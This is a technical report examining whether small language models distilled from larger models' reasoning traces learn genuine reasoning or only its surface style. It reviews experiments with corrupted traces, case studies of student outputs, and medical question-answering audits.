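# Whether Small Models Trained on a Larger Model's Reasoning Learn to Reason or Only to Sound as if They Do

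## What is copied when a small model is trained on a larger model's reasoning

Reasoning distillation trains a small language model, the student, on worked solutions written by a larger model, the teacher. Each solution contains a reasoning trace, which is the text of the intermediate steps the teacher writes before its final answer. For an easy word problem, such as how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3, the trace may be two short sentences, one working out that the cans hold 6 balls and one adding 5 and 6. Recent teachers often write thousands of words in which they restate the problem, try an approach, express doubt about it, check it and start again.

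After such training, the student's traces look much like the teacher's, and its test scores usually rise. The student may have learned to carry out steps it couldn't before, or it may have learned mainly the wording and layout of a worked solution and gained whatever benefit those bring. The training procedure can produce either result, and a higher score doesn't show which one occurred.

### How the training works

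*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) describes the procedure in three steps. First, the teacher, here a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), receives a question with a known answer and an instruction to think step by step, and writes a trace and an answer. Second, a program compares that answer with the known one and discards the sample if they differ. Third, the student trains on the remaining samples through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which it learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Many projects draw several traces per question and keep every correct one, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "rejection sampling fine-tuning".

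The filter checks only the final answer, so a trace with faulty reasoning passes if it reaches the right one, which happens most easily on multiple-choice questions. Ho and colleagues found reasoning errors in 27.6% of the teacher's correct completions on Date Understanding, a multiple-choice test about calendar dates. The obvious remedy is to check every step, but this is hard to do at scale. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models much of this research uses, tried rewarding individual steps during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that it was hard to define what counts as one step, that automatic judges may do the job badly, and that human judges cannot keep up with the volume.

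In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) got more usable traces by putting the correct answer into the teacher's prompt before it wrote the steps. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, the share of traces ending in the right answer rose from 59.98% to 79.37%. Such a trace cannot record how the teacher found the answer, because the teacher was given it. Magister and colleagues looked through some of the changed traces and judged that most of the gain came from repaired steps and little from copying the correct answer onto the end of an otherwise unchanged trace.

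### What the loss counts

Fine-tuning adjusts the student so as to lower a single quantity, the loss:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Here x is the question, and y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of the teacher's trace and answer, in order. The term p(y_t | …) is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote at position t, given the question and everything the teacher wrote before it. The sum runs over all the tokens, so the loss is low when the student gives the teacher's whole text a high probability.

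Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, print a trace for a puzzle about a juggler who has 16 balls, half of them golf balls, with half of the golf balls blue. Cut down to three lines, such a trace might run:

> Half of 16 is 8, so there are 8 golf balls.
> Wait, let me double-check that.
> Half of those are blue, so the answer is 4.

The formula gives "4", the token that decides the problem, no more weight than "Wait". If the student assigns each of them a probability of 0.25, each adds −log 0.25, or about 1.39, to the loss. In practice, the filler can easily add more to the loss than the answer does. Suppose that before distillation the student almost never writes "Wait" at such a point (probability 0.01) but can already halve 8 (probability 0.9). "Wait" then adds 4.6 to the loss and "4" adds 0.1, so the early updates mostly train the habit of writing "Wait". The formula also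 does not depend on whether the teacher's answer is correct. If the teacher had written "so the answer is 5", the same formula would have raised the probability of 5.

A student may still learn more than style. Across hundreds of thousands of problems, the deciding token changes from one trace to the next, from 4 to 17 for example, and stock phrases do not predict it. A student that can do the arithmetic reaches a lower loss than one that cannot, so the loss favours real computation wherever that is the best way to predict the next token. Experiments are needed to determine whether a small model learns the computation or a simpler pattern that works nearly as well on the training problems.

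In the formula, the earlier tokens y_1 … y_{t−1} always come from the teacher, which is called teacher forcing. The student is therefore trained to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. The training text includes a recovery from a mistake only where the teacher made one and wrote down the correction.

Teacher models often learn to write "wait" in a different way. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model is rewarded for its own attempts, here for a correct final answer in the required format. The word "wait" was nearly absent from its traces early on and spiked after about 8,000 training steps. The reward depended on the answer that followed the word, though this does not prove that the word was useful. In distillation, the student lowers its loss by predicting the word where the teacher wrote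 it, regardless of what the student would write next.

### Right answers, true steps, and steps that matter

The first distillation papers mostly measured how often the final answer was right, and by that measure the method worked, within limits. Ho and colleagues' largest student model, with 6.7 billion parameters, went from 5% to 33% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and to 53% when they trained it on up to 64 different traces per problem. Training it on answers alone gave 15%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, training on answers alone did better, with 76% against 57% for traces. Magister and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter student, T5 XXL, scored 8.11% on GSM8K when trained on answers alone and 21.99% when trained on traces.

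A score of this kind measures whether the answer is right. It doesn't measure whether the written steps are true or whether they produced the answer. Steps that did produce the answer are usually called faithful. People often fail to distinguish these three properties, but the early papers already contain responses that have some of them and not others.

Magister and colleagues used a program to recompute each equation in the student's traces and carry the corrected results forward. This raised the GSM8K score from 21.99% to 38.21%. So on roughly 16 problems in every 100, the student had chosen workable operations but got the arithmetic wrong, though the original score alone doesn't show this. But when Ho and colleagues read samples of their students' work on GSM8K and on AQuA, a harder set of algebra questions, they concluded that most of the correct answers were correct only by chance.

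Faithfulness can fail while everything on the page is true. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained students on two tasks at once, with the loss

L = L_label + λ L_rationale

where the first term covers predicting the answer, the second covers writing out the teacher's reasons, and λ sets the balance. A prefix on the input selects the task. With one prefix the student outputs only the answer, with the other only the reasons. The method worked well: on one benchmark a student of 770 million parameters beat PaLM, a model of 540 billion that had a few worked examples in its prompt, after training on 80% of the available data. But this student answers without writing any steps. Learning to produce reasons evidently improved something inside it, and yet the reasons it writes under the other prefix, however sound, played no part in the answer. Most later students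 write the trace first and the answer after it, so the answer could depend on the trace. Whether it does needs a test of its own. Answers and steps can even move in opposite directions, as they do in a medical audit that a later section describes.

### The style of ChatGPT without its knowledge

In 2023 many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's output, and some reported that their models nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversation. Crowd workers compared the small models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the small models' answers as equal or better.

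On the Natural Questions benchmark, however, which tests factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter student fell from 17 to 10 after training and the 13-billion-parameter student from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores on coding and on a broad exam of academic subjects did not improve either. The students did become more like ChatGPT in style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81%, close to the 83% for ChatGPT's own second attempts. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked how one family of learning algorithms improves on another, the best student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, in ChatGPT's format, but the content was wrong throughout.

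This is the best early evidence for imitation without substance, but it applies only partly to reasoning distillation. The training texts were ordinary chat answers, mostly without long worked solutions, and nobody had filtered them for correctness. Much of the failure also concerned facts, which a student cannot work out if it never stored them. Narrow imitation worked better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the two students on some 6,000 generated questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, the students' scores rose to 22 and 27. In their view, a model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, its first and by far largest round of training on general text, and fine-tuning brings out what is already there. If so, a student's gains from reasoning traces might also come from old skills that the new format brings out.

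### The DeepSeek-R1 students

In January 2025 DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 and six distilled students, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, whose weights anyone could download. The students became the usual test subjects in studies of what distillation transfers. DeepSeek fine-tuned each of them for two to three passes over about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 were reasoning traces, which averaged more than 6,000 tokens in mathematics, and 200,000 were samples of other kinds, such as writing and translation. The paper describes the source of the traces once as R1 itself and once as an earlier checkpoint (a saved stage of training) from the first round of RL. DeepSeek drew several responses per question and kept the correct ones. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, so the filter selected for form as well as correctness. DeepSeek did not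 train the students with RL.

| Student | Starting checkpoint | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 |

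AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o, a much larger general model of the time, scored 9.3 on AIME and 49.9 on GPQA Diamond. The smallest student scored about three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but well below it on GPQA Diamond.

The second column matters because showing what distillation did requires a comparison with the base student, the same model before distillation. DeepSeek's score table compares the six students with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but leaves out their starting checkpoints. The two smallest students started from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, the 70B student from a model already tuned to follow instructions, and the other three from general pre-trained models without that tuning. If someone compares R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct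 on a medical exam, any difference mixes the effect of R1's traces with the effects of extra mathematics training and missing instruction tuning. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), a study of how much these students write on easy and hard problems, includes pre-distillation models for comparison, but not all later work does. Researchers who want full control can train their own student. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* is an open replication of the 7B model, trained on 350,000 verified R1 traces, and it also starts from a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

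### Two readings and their predictions

Lippmann and Yang ask whether distilled models have internalised the larger model's reasoning or are replicating its style. In this report, surface imitation means reproducing the wording, length and layout of reasoning without being able to carry out the steps reliably. Genuine reasoning means steps that the student gets right on new problems and on which its answer depends. This working definition does not cover inner experience.

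*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, leans towards the view that small models learn to reason, because distilled models show some generalisation to new types of problem. It also points out that distillation beats RL for small models. DeepSeek's comparison supports this. The 32B student reached 72.6% on AIME, while the same starting model reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of RL. These scores are a good reason to distil, but the student could have achieved its result either by learning to reason or by imitating how reasoning sounds. Experiments that change something and observe the effect can distinguish the two.

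| What changes | Surface imitation predicts | Genuine reasoning predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The training traces contain wrong reasoning in the right style | Scores rise about as much as with correct traces | Most of the gain disappears |
| The problem has new numbers, an irrelevant detail or a reversed condition | The student follows the familiar pattern and misses the change | The answer changes when it should and only then |
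| Someone plants an error in a half-written trace | The student writes phrases of checking but leaves the error, or its answer ignores the trace | The student finds the error, or its answer shifts with it |
| The field is absent from the training traces | The layout carries over and accuracy does not | Accuracy improves too, where the student has the facts it needs |

None of these tests is conclusive. If students improve after training on wrong traces (see the section on such training), the style of the traces may have brought out an ability the students already had before training, as Gudibande and colleagues would expect. If a student carries a planted error through to a wrong answer, its answer depends on the trace, but the student also isn't checking what it reads. A student may also really do the arithmetic and only imitate the checking.

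*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) rejects the opposition between reasoning and imitating it. It argues that people, too, often work through problems by routines they have copied and never fully understood, and that this sort of imitation can count as reasoning, though a brittle kind. This is a reasonable point about the word "reasoning", but it doesn't change the predictions in the table, because altered problems and unfamiliar fields would expose that brittleness.

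An early trial of the last kind gave different results on two tasks. Magister and colleagues trained T5 XXL on short symbolic puzzles, with traces built from a fixed template, and tested it on longer ones. When trained to join the last letters of two words, it scored 0% on three words with or without traces. When trained to track a coin through two flips, it scored 86.7% on three flips with traces and 13.1% without. But on four flips, it scored 70.5% with traces and 73.8% without.

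## Four answers read line by line, and what a single example can prove

The most direct way to find out what produced a test score is to read the traces. In a case study, a researcher splits the traces of one or a few answers into steps and asks whether each step is true, whether it follows from the earlier steps, and whether the final answer depends on it. Reading alone can usually settle the first two questions but rarely the third, which is the question of faithfulness.

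Each of the four answers below allows more than one reading.

### A translation with no final answer

*Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba, prints excerpts from a distilled student's attempt to translate one line of Chinese into English. The line is a stock customer-service greeting that means roughly "Hello, glad to be of service, how can I help you?"

The student's first version opens with "Okay" instead of "Hello" and ends by asking whether the customer has any questions. The student then writes that this is not correct, adds that the original is in Chinese and that the translation should be accurate, and copies the sentence out again. Next it correctly explains that the opening characters mean "Hello" or "Hi" and that the phrase after them means being very pleased to serve someone. After another "Wait", it correctly describes the line as a greeting with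 an offer of help. It then writes "Hello, I'm happy to help you. How can I assist you?", which would do as a final answer. But the student goes on to a variant that is no better, then to another "Wait" and another "Alternatively", and the trace ends without an answer.

Two other traces in the same table end this way. In one, the student has to find the probability that every man faces a woman when five men and nine women stand at random around a circle. It correctly counts 13! circular arrangements of 14 people, then gets stuck repeating half a sentence about rotation. In the other, it has to describe a computer science degree without using the words "computer" or "science". It finds a workable description, about designing software and how information is stored, then follows it with one "Alternatively" after another.

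Yin and colleagues call this "formalistic long-time thinking", meaning that small models copy the reasoning patterns of large ones without internalising the logic. On this view, the student has learned that "Wait" tends to follow a draft, whether or not the draft is good. This is plausible because the student was trained with teacher forcing, so during training it never had to decide whether a draft of its own was good enough.

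But the student did translate the sentence. It analysed the phrases correctly, and its later version improved on its first, so at least one "Wait" came before a real correction. It lacked a way to detect that it had finished. That defect is serious, since the user gets no answer, but it is narrower than failing to take in the logic of the task, and the printed trace supports the narrower diagnosis better. The circle problem may show a different fault. Language models can fall into loops because a phrase that has occurred several times becomes a likely continuation, and the circle answer, which repeats half a sentence almost word for word, looks like such a loop.

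The table leaves out the base student's answer to the same request, so we can't tell whether distillation caused the failure. The base student might also have rambled instead of translating the greeting in one line.

Yin and colleagues measured how often outputs were ineffective in students trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of a better and a worse solution. They built the solutions themselves. When the better solutions were short instead of long, the share of ineffective outputs fell from 22.36% to 4.00% on English instruction-following but rose from 51.66% to 60.00% on AIME. So the problem extends well beyond three traces, and it depends on the training data and the task. These figures don't give the rate for students fine-tuned directly on a teacher's traces, which the printed examples are meant to illustrate.

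### The wrong label and the right fact

A reader has to judge each step of the translation trace by eye. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) avoided this by building training traces with two steps, both of which a program can check. The questions come from CoTemp QA, a dataset about events that coincide in time. One step names the relation between the two events, which is "equal", "overlap", "during" or "mix". The other quotes from the passage the fact that answers the question.

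In the printed example, the passage lists ten facts about a man named Morus Hasratyan, and the question is which other employer he worked for while he was at Haigazian University. He was at the university from 1965 to 1966 and at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, so the correct relation is "during" and the answer is the museum. A student model built on Qwen3-1.7B and trained on correct traces writes that the relation is "equal" and then quotes the fact about the museum.

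"Equal" would mean that the two jobs covered the same period. No other job in the passage ran from 1965 to 1966, so a student that searched for one would have found none. The second step is right, but it doesn't follow from the first.

Someone who suspects imitation will point out that the first step is a fixed sentence with one blank, and that the student filled the blank with one of the four words it saw there in training. On a more generous reading, the student compared the dates but used the wrong term for what it found, as a person can. The question can be answered without the label, because the museum job is the only other job in the list that overlaps with 1965–66, so a search for any overlap finds it.

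The table also includes other models' outputs for the same question. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B answers "Bishop's University", where the man worked in the 1970s. After fine-tuning on questions and answers alone, it gives the museum. So a student could learn to answer this question correctly without learning to write either step. Bhambri and colleagues also trained a student built on Llama-3.2-1B on deliberately wrong traces. It writes "overlap", twice quotes a fact about a job at an air force college in February 1959, and then answers with the museum. That fact can't have been its reason for the answer. The fact the Qwen student quoted could have been its reason, but its output would look the same if it were not. The next section covers how such students scored when Bhambri and colleagues trained and tested them on whole datasets.

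### Two eye drops that both work

An answer can also be right while its explanation leaves out the most important consideration. *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning Distillation for Small Language Models in Knowledge-Intensive Tasks* (2023) gives small models reference passages to make up for what they don't know. One of its examples pairs a passage about emedastine, an antihistamine eye drop, with an explanation that recommends a different antihistamine, ketotifen. The explanation attributes the patient's symptoms to allergic conjunctivitis, an allergic inflammation of the eye's surface, and adds that antihistamine drops can treat it. It then gives a reason against each alternative: erythromycin ointment is for bacterial infections, warm compresses may ease the symptoms without treating the cause, and fluorometholone, a steroid, treats inflammation but not the allergic response.

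*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reprints an exam question that includes all four treatments as options, and it is very probably the question that the explanation is about. A 35-year-old teacher has had itchy, watery eyes for a week and has been sneezing, as he did around springtime a year earlier. Both eyes are red, but his vision, pupils and the front chamber of the eye are normal. The fifth option is latanoprost, a glaucoma drug, which the explanation doesn't mention.

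The diagnosis fits these symptoms. According to the Merck Manuals, antihistamine drops such as ketotifen may be enough in mild cases. Steroid drops reduce inflammation more, but they can raise eye pressure, cause cataracts and make infection more likely, so patients should not use them for more than a few weeks without close monitoring by an ophthalmologist. Either drug would probably relieve the itching, but ketotifen is the better choice because it carries less risk.

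The explanation therefore reaches the right drug for a poor reason. Allergic conjunctivitis is itself an inflammation, so treating inflammation is no reason to rule out a drug, and the explanation leaves out the risks that do count against fluorometholone. Surface imitation would produce this kind of text, which looks like a review of the options but leaves out the weighing. Other parts could come from genuine reasoning. The passage about emedastine doesn't mention ketotifen, so the step from one antihistamine to the other required knowledge from elsewhere, and the reason for rejecting the antibiotic is sound.

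The missing comparison could come from a lack of judgement or a lack of knowledge. "Most appropriate" calls for weighing the side effects of steroid drops, and the model may have learned those side effects without weighing them, or may never have learned them. The explanation would omit them in either case, so the text alone can't show which happened. A researcher could ask the model for the side effects of fluorometholone in a fresh prompt, or add the risks to the question and see whether the explanation changes.

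A grader who checks only the final answer would accept this explanation, and so would a filter that selects training traces the same way. A student model trained on it would then learn the faulty exclusion along with the right choice.

An exam's answer key can also be at fault. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, audited MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They traced the 63 questions that OpenAI's o1 model got wrong back to their original question banks. Fourteen lacked a necessary figure, and another 12 contained ambiguities that the question banks had since corrected. Together these made up 41% of o1's apparent errors. That share doesn't apply to a small student model, because the 26 questions are only 2% of the test and a weak model also fails many sound ones.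 In the eye-drop case, ketotifen looks defensible as the right answer, since the symptoms are mild and recent, and the Merck Manuals start with antihistamines. It remains unclear whether the explanation lacks judgement or knowledge, and a later section describes an attempt to measure the two separately.

### The right option and a false step about the kidney

Unlike these three cases, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows a full trace from one model both before and after distillation. The student is Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on medical traces from a DeepSeek model. Both versions correctly choose D on the same MedQA question, and both write a step evaluating option C. The base student's step is correct, but in the distilled student's step, an impaired ability to dilute urine is treated as an impaired ability to concentrate it.

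Failing to dilute urine and failing to concentrate it are nearly opposite problems. A kidney that can't dilute urine retains surplus water, which makes the sodium in the blood too dilute, while one that can't concentrate urine loses water and leaves the patient thirsty. A reader who relied on this step could draw the wrong conclusion about how much a patient should drink, even though the exam answer is right.

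Surface imitation easily explains the mistake. The two phrases appear in similar sentences and sound equally expert, and substituting one for the other adds very little to the loss over a whole trace. Limited capacity is a less convincing explanation, because the same 8-billion-parameter model made the distinction before distillation.

The false step concerns an option the student rejected, so its choice of D may still rest on other steps that are sound. The difference between the distilled and base students could also be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues sampled the audited answers at a temperature of about 0.7, so the model picked each token partly at random. In another sample, the distilled student might have got the kidney right and the base student might have got it wrong. Asking each version the question twenty times would show whether the training had made a consistent difference.

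### What one example can establish

A single example can refute a general claim. The kidney step disproves the claim that a model which picks the right option must have reasoned correctly, and how Jiang and colleagues found it doesn't matter. An example can also suggest a mechanism worth testing. The translation trace, for instance, raises the question of what makes a student model stop, which an accuracy score would not suggest.

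It can't supply a rate, mainly because authors choose their examples. Suppose a student makes a certain kind of mistake in 1 trace out of 100, and a researcher reads 500 traces in search of a good illustration. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

For a student that makes the mistake in 30 traces out of 100, the chance is practically 1. The researcher would print much the same example in either case, so it gives readers almost no information about which kind of student produced it. The impressive traces that developers pick for announcements have the same weakness. Yin and colleagues were introducing a training method meant to correct the fault shown in their table. They had good reason to print clear examples of the fault, but readers should not assume those examples are typical.

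A tiny sample gives an imprecise estimate of the failure rate, even when it is drawn at random. If a researcher draws one trace at random and it fails, the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any failure rate from 2.5% upwards. If the researcher instead draws 150 steps at random and finds errors in 30% of them, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way.

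### From examples to evidence

Researchers can add most of what a case study lacks, and Jiang and colleagues added much of it through the design of their audit. The audit covers the full MedQA test set, including their kidney example, and the section on medicine reports its results.

The paired comparison tests the same student before and after distillation on the same questions. If b_i is the share of false steps in the base student's trace on question i, and d_i the share in the distilled student's trace, the comparison takes the average of d_i − b_i. A hard question tends to raise both terms, so its difficulty largely cancels out. This works only if both traces are processed the same way, and Jiang and colleagues used one rule for splitting traces into steps and one set of instructions for judging them. They trained each student only once, so some of a difference could still come from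 that particular run, though they repeated the comparison with students of other sizes and from other model families.

A language model judged most of the steps. To check its judgments, two clinical experts independently labelled 450 steps, 150 each from the base student, the distilled student and the teacher. Each set of 150 contained 30 steps for each of five roles, such as proposing a diagnosis or ruling out an option. Sampling the roles equally ensured enough of the rarer kinds of step but distorted their proportions, so Jiang and colleagues afterwards weighted each group by how common it was in the full set of eligible traces. They left out steps that the model judge had marked as uncertain, so the experts' figures don't cover those.

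The experts did not know which model had written a step or how the model judge had labelled it. Otherwise, they might have dismissed a "Wait" as padding in the distilled student's trace but accepted it as careful checking in the teacher's. The blinding was probably imperfect, because an attentive reader might have noticed that the base student wrote numbered outlines more often and the distilled student wrote smoother prose.

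With two raters it is possible to measure how far a verdict depends on who gives it. The experts gave the same label to 81.6% of the steps. They would have agreed on many by luck, because both called most steps correct. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Their κ was 0.556, which implies a p_e of about 0.59. The experts achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance, a level usually described as moderate. The two specialists disagreed on nearly one step in five, so one author's verdict on one printed step deserves at least as much doubt. The verdict on the kidney step is better supported than most, since both experts and the model judge flagged that step.

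Finally, the researchers need to decide what counts as a failure before they look at the results, because knowing whether the answer was right can affect how they label the reasoning. "Wait, that's not correct" looks like self-correction in a trace that reaches the right answer and like empty reflection in one that doesn't. A rule might count a check as real only if it changes a wrong step or confirms a particular right one. Under Jiang and colleagues' rule, a step is an error if any claim in it is factually false, however confident it sounds.

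Liu and colleagues built their categories from the traces instead. Two coders separately read five of o1's wrong answers, agreed on a guideline, and repeated this with new batches until they had covered all 37 errors left after they removed the flawed questions. This is a good way to discover kinds of failure that nobody had thought to list. But categories made to fit 37 traces will fit those 37 well, so counts from other traces are stronger evidence. The team partly addressed this by applying the scheme to three more models, though on the same 37 questions.

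The coding scheme also determines which failures can be counted. A search for false statements would catch the kidney step and the mislabelled time relation. It would find almost nothing wrong in the translation trace, where the problem is that the student never stops, and it would miss the risks that the eye-drop explanation leaves out. Liu and colleagues' scheme has a category that fits this omission, failing to weigh risks against benefits, and they put three of o1's 37 errors in it. But they coded only wrong answers, so they would have excluded the eye-drop explanation, which reached the right answer.

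## Students trained on reasoning that is wrong

Training a student on deliberately wrong traces helps show what it learns from training, which reading finished traces can't do. Four groups of researchers have tried this since 2024. Much of the apparent disagreement between their results comes from the groups making different parts of the trace wrong.

### Scrambled explanations

The oldest of the four experiments used short explanations of everyday facts. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small models on multiple-choice questions, with explanations from the larger Mistral-7B-Instruct. They placed the explanation either before the answer or after it. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't influence it. Students trained that way nevertheless did better, for all three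 models on all three datasets. The scores of GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA are typical:

| Training text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1 |
| Explanation, then answer | 67.2 |
| Answer, then explanation | 70.9 |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 34.6 |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 69.6 |

When the explanation followed the answer, shuffling its words did almost no harm. Replacing the explanation with a few key words worked just as well, at 71.3%. So part of the benefit of distillation can come from associating the right words with a question during training, which doesn't require the student to reason when it answers.

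This result does not extend to the fourth row, where the shuffled words came before the answer. Accuracy there fell far below that of the student trained without explanations, and another student, Phi-1.5, dropped to 19.4%, about what guessing among five options would give. The text a student writes before its answer therefore affects the answer, but it is less clear that the reasoning in that text is responsible. In the example that Wadhwa and colleagues print, the explanation opens with "The answer is B because", so the student states its answer before giving any reason, and shuffling mixes the letter B in with the other words.

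### Sound steps with a wrong final answer

Lippmann and Yang worked with much longer traces. They first looked for common features in 16,710 traces that had led R1 to a right answer. They used search patterns to find phrases they call pivots, which signal a change of direction. The four kinds of pivot signal that the model has noticed a mistake ("Wait"), is checking its work ("Let me check"), is trying a new approach ("What if"), or is combining earlier results ("Now I see how"). The average trace had 2,713 tokens and 93.5 pivots, and 96.1% of traces contained at least three of the four kinds.

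These counts are looser than they seem. About 68 of the pivots in an average trace are the joining kind, which includes words as ordinary as "Therefore", while explicit verification phrases appear only 1.4 times. Lippmann and Yang write that unsuccessful traces often lack pivots, but they counted pivots only in successful ones.

Lippmann and Yang then had GPT-4o, which has no special training in reasoning, write traces in this style. They listed the pivots in the prompt and asked for four stages: framing the problem, exploring, verifying and combining the results. GPT-4o had up to five attempts at each question, and they kept the first correct one. This gave 18,242 imitation traces, with about as many pivots as R1's (89 per trace, compared with 93). They cut a set of R1 traces to the same size. For another set, they had GPT-4o-mini replace the final answer of each imitation trace with a wrong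 one in a similar format, such as 9.11 in place of 9.9. The last set contained only questions and answers.

The table gives each student's scores in per cent on MATH500 (500 competition problems), AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, in that order.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base student) | 36.4 / 6.7 / 26.3 | 52.8 / 10.0 / 28.8 | 76.8 / 16.7 / 49.0 |
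| Questions and answers only | 40.6 / 6.7 / 26.9 | 56.2 / 13.3 / 30.0 | 78.8 / 20.0 / 49.8 |
| Imitation traces, wrong answers | 48.2 / 10.0 / 28.4 | 62.8 / 20.0 / 29.9 | 80.2 / 26.7 / 51.3 |
| Imitation traces, right answers | 64.2 / 16.7 / 29.3 | 77.0 / 33.3 / 34.8 | 83.4 / 46.7 / 53.0 |
| R1 traces, right answers | 68.4 / 23.3 / 31.3 | 78.2 / 33.3 / 38.9 | 89.0 / 53.3 / 56.1 |

Students trained on traces with wrong answers outperformed the base student in all nine comparisons, which is the paper's best-known result. But in all nine they did worse than students trained on the same traces with right answers, by 0.9 to 20 points. On MATH500, their gain over the base student was 41% to 52% of the gain from traces with right answers. If students only imitated the surface of the traces, nearly all of the gain should remain, and if they learned to reason, most of it should disappear, so the result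 falls between the two.

This experiment is also a weaker test of wrong reasoning than it appears, because only the final answer changed. Lippmann and Yang point out that the steps before it were still correct, so they don't claim that style alone improves reasoning. An imitation trace averages 2,101 tokens, and the answer is only a few of them, so nearly all of the training signal stayed the same. The Llama student still lost 16 points on MATH500, a surprisingly large drop for such a small change. It may have learned to finish a sound derivation with a number that doesn't follow from it. Grading the last result in the body of the student's trace, instead of the final answer, would show whether this happened.

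The design also lacks a set of correct solutions written in a plain style, so we can't tell whether the gain from the imitation traces comes from the pivots, the worked steps or the length.

### Random digits and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered the reasoning steps themselves in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. Their student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and their teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size, so this is evidence about copying traces more than about small models. They trained the student on 4,618 correct maths traces and on altered versions of them, and averaged its scores over MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (another American maths competition) and OlympiadBench.

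| Training traces | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base student) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| As many traces that reached a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| All reflection keywords removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, only the final write-up left | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

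Small differences in this table mean little. AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem moves the average by 0.8 points, and removing 20% of the keywords gave a lower score (62.3) than removing 50% (65.9). The 3.2-point loss from wrong answers could be mostly noise. The loss of about 10 points from shuffling is much harder to attribute to noise, especially because scores fell steadily as the share of shuffled steps increased.

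The student trained on shuffled steps comes close to pure surface imitation. It wrote long traces full of reflection words, and more than 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Yet it scored no better than the base student. A student trained on traces with those words removed kept about two thirds of the gain. These results are strong evidence that reflection words do not produce the gain by themselves.

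Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps hardly does. But the order of steps depends partly on their content. A step usually uses a result from an earlier one, so a student trained on a shuffled trace sees results used before they are derived, and the trace is no longer an argument even if every sentence in it is true.

The digit experiment also supports the slogan less than it seems to. Suppose that each digit has a chance c of being swapped for a random one from 0 to 9. Where the original trace had a 7, the student then sees

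P(7) = (1 − c) + c/10, and P(any other given digit) = c/10.

With c = 0.7, the correct digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong one 7% of the time. A student that picks the likeliest digit would still pick the right one, because the random errors are spread evenly across the wrong digits. With c = 1, all ten digits are equally likely, so the student can't learn which is correct. This calculation is idealised, since the digits earlier in the trace are corrupted too, but it predicts the pattern Li and colleagues found, with mild losses up to 70% corruption and a steep drop at 100%. The student tolerated noise in the numbers but still learned from them. If it had ignored them, scrambling every digit would have left its score near the base student's 56.7%, but the score was 2.7%.

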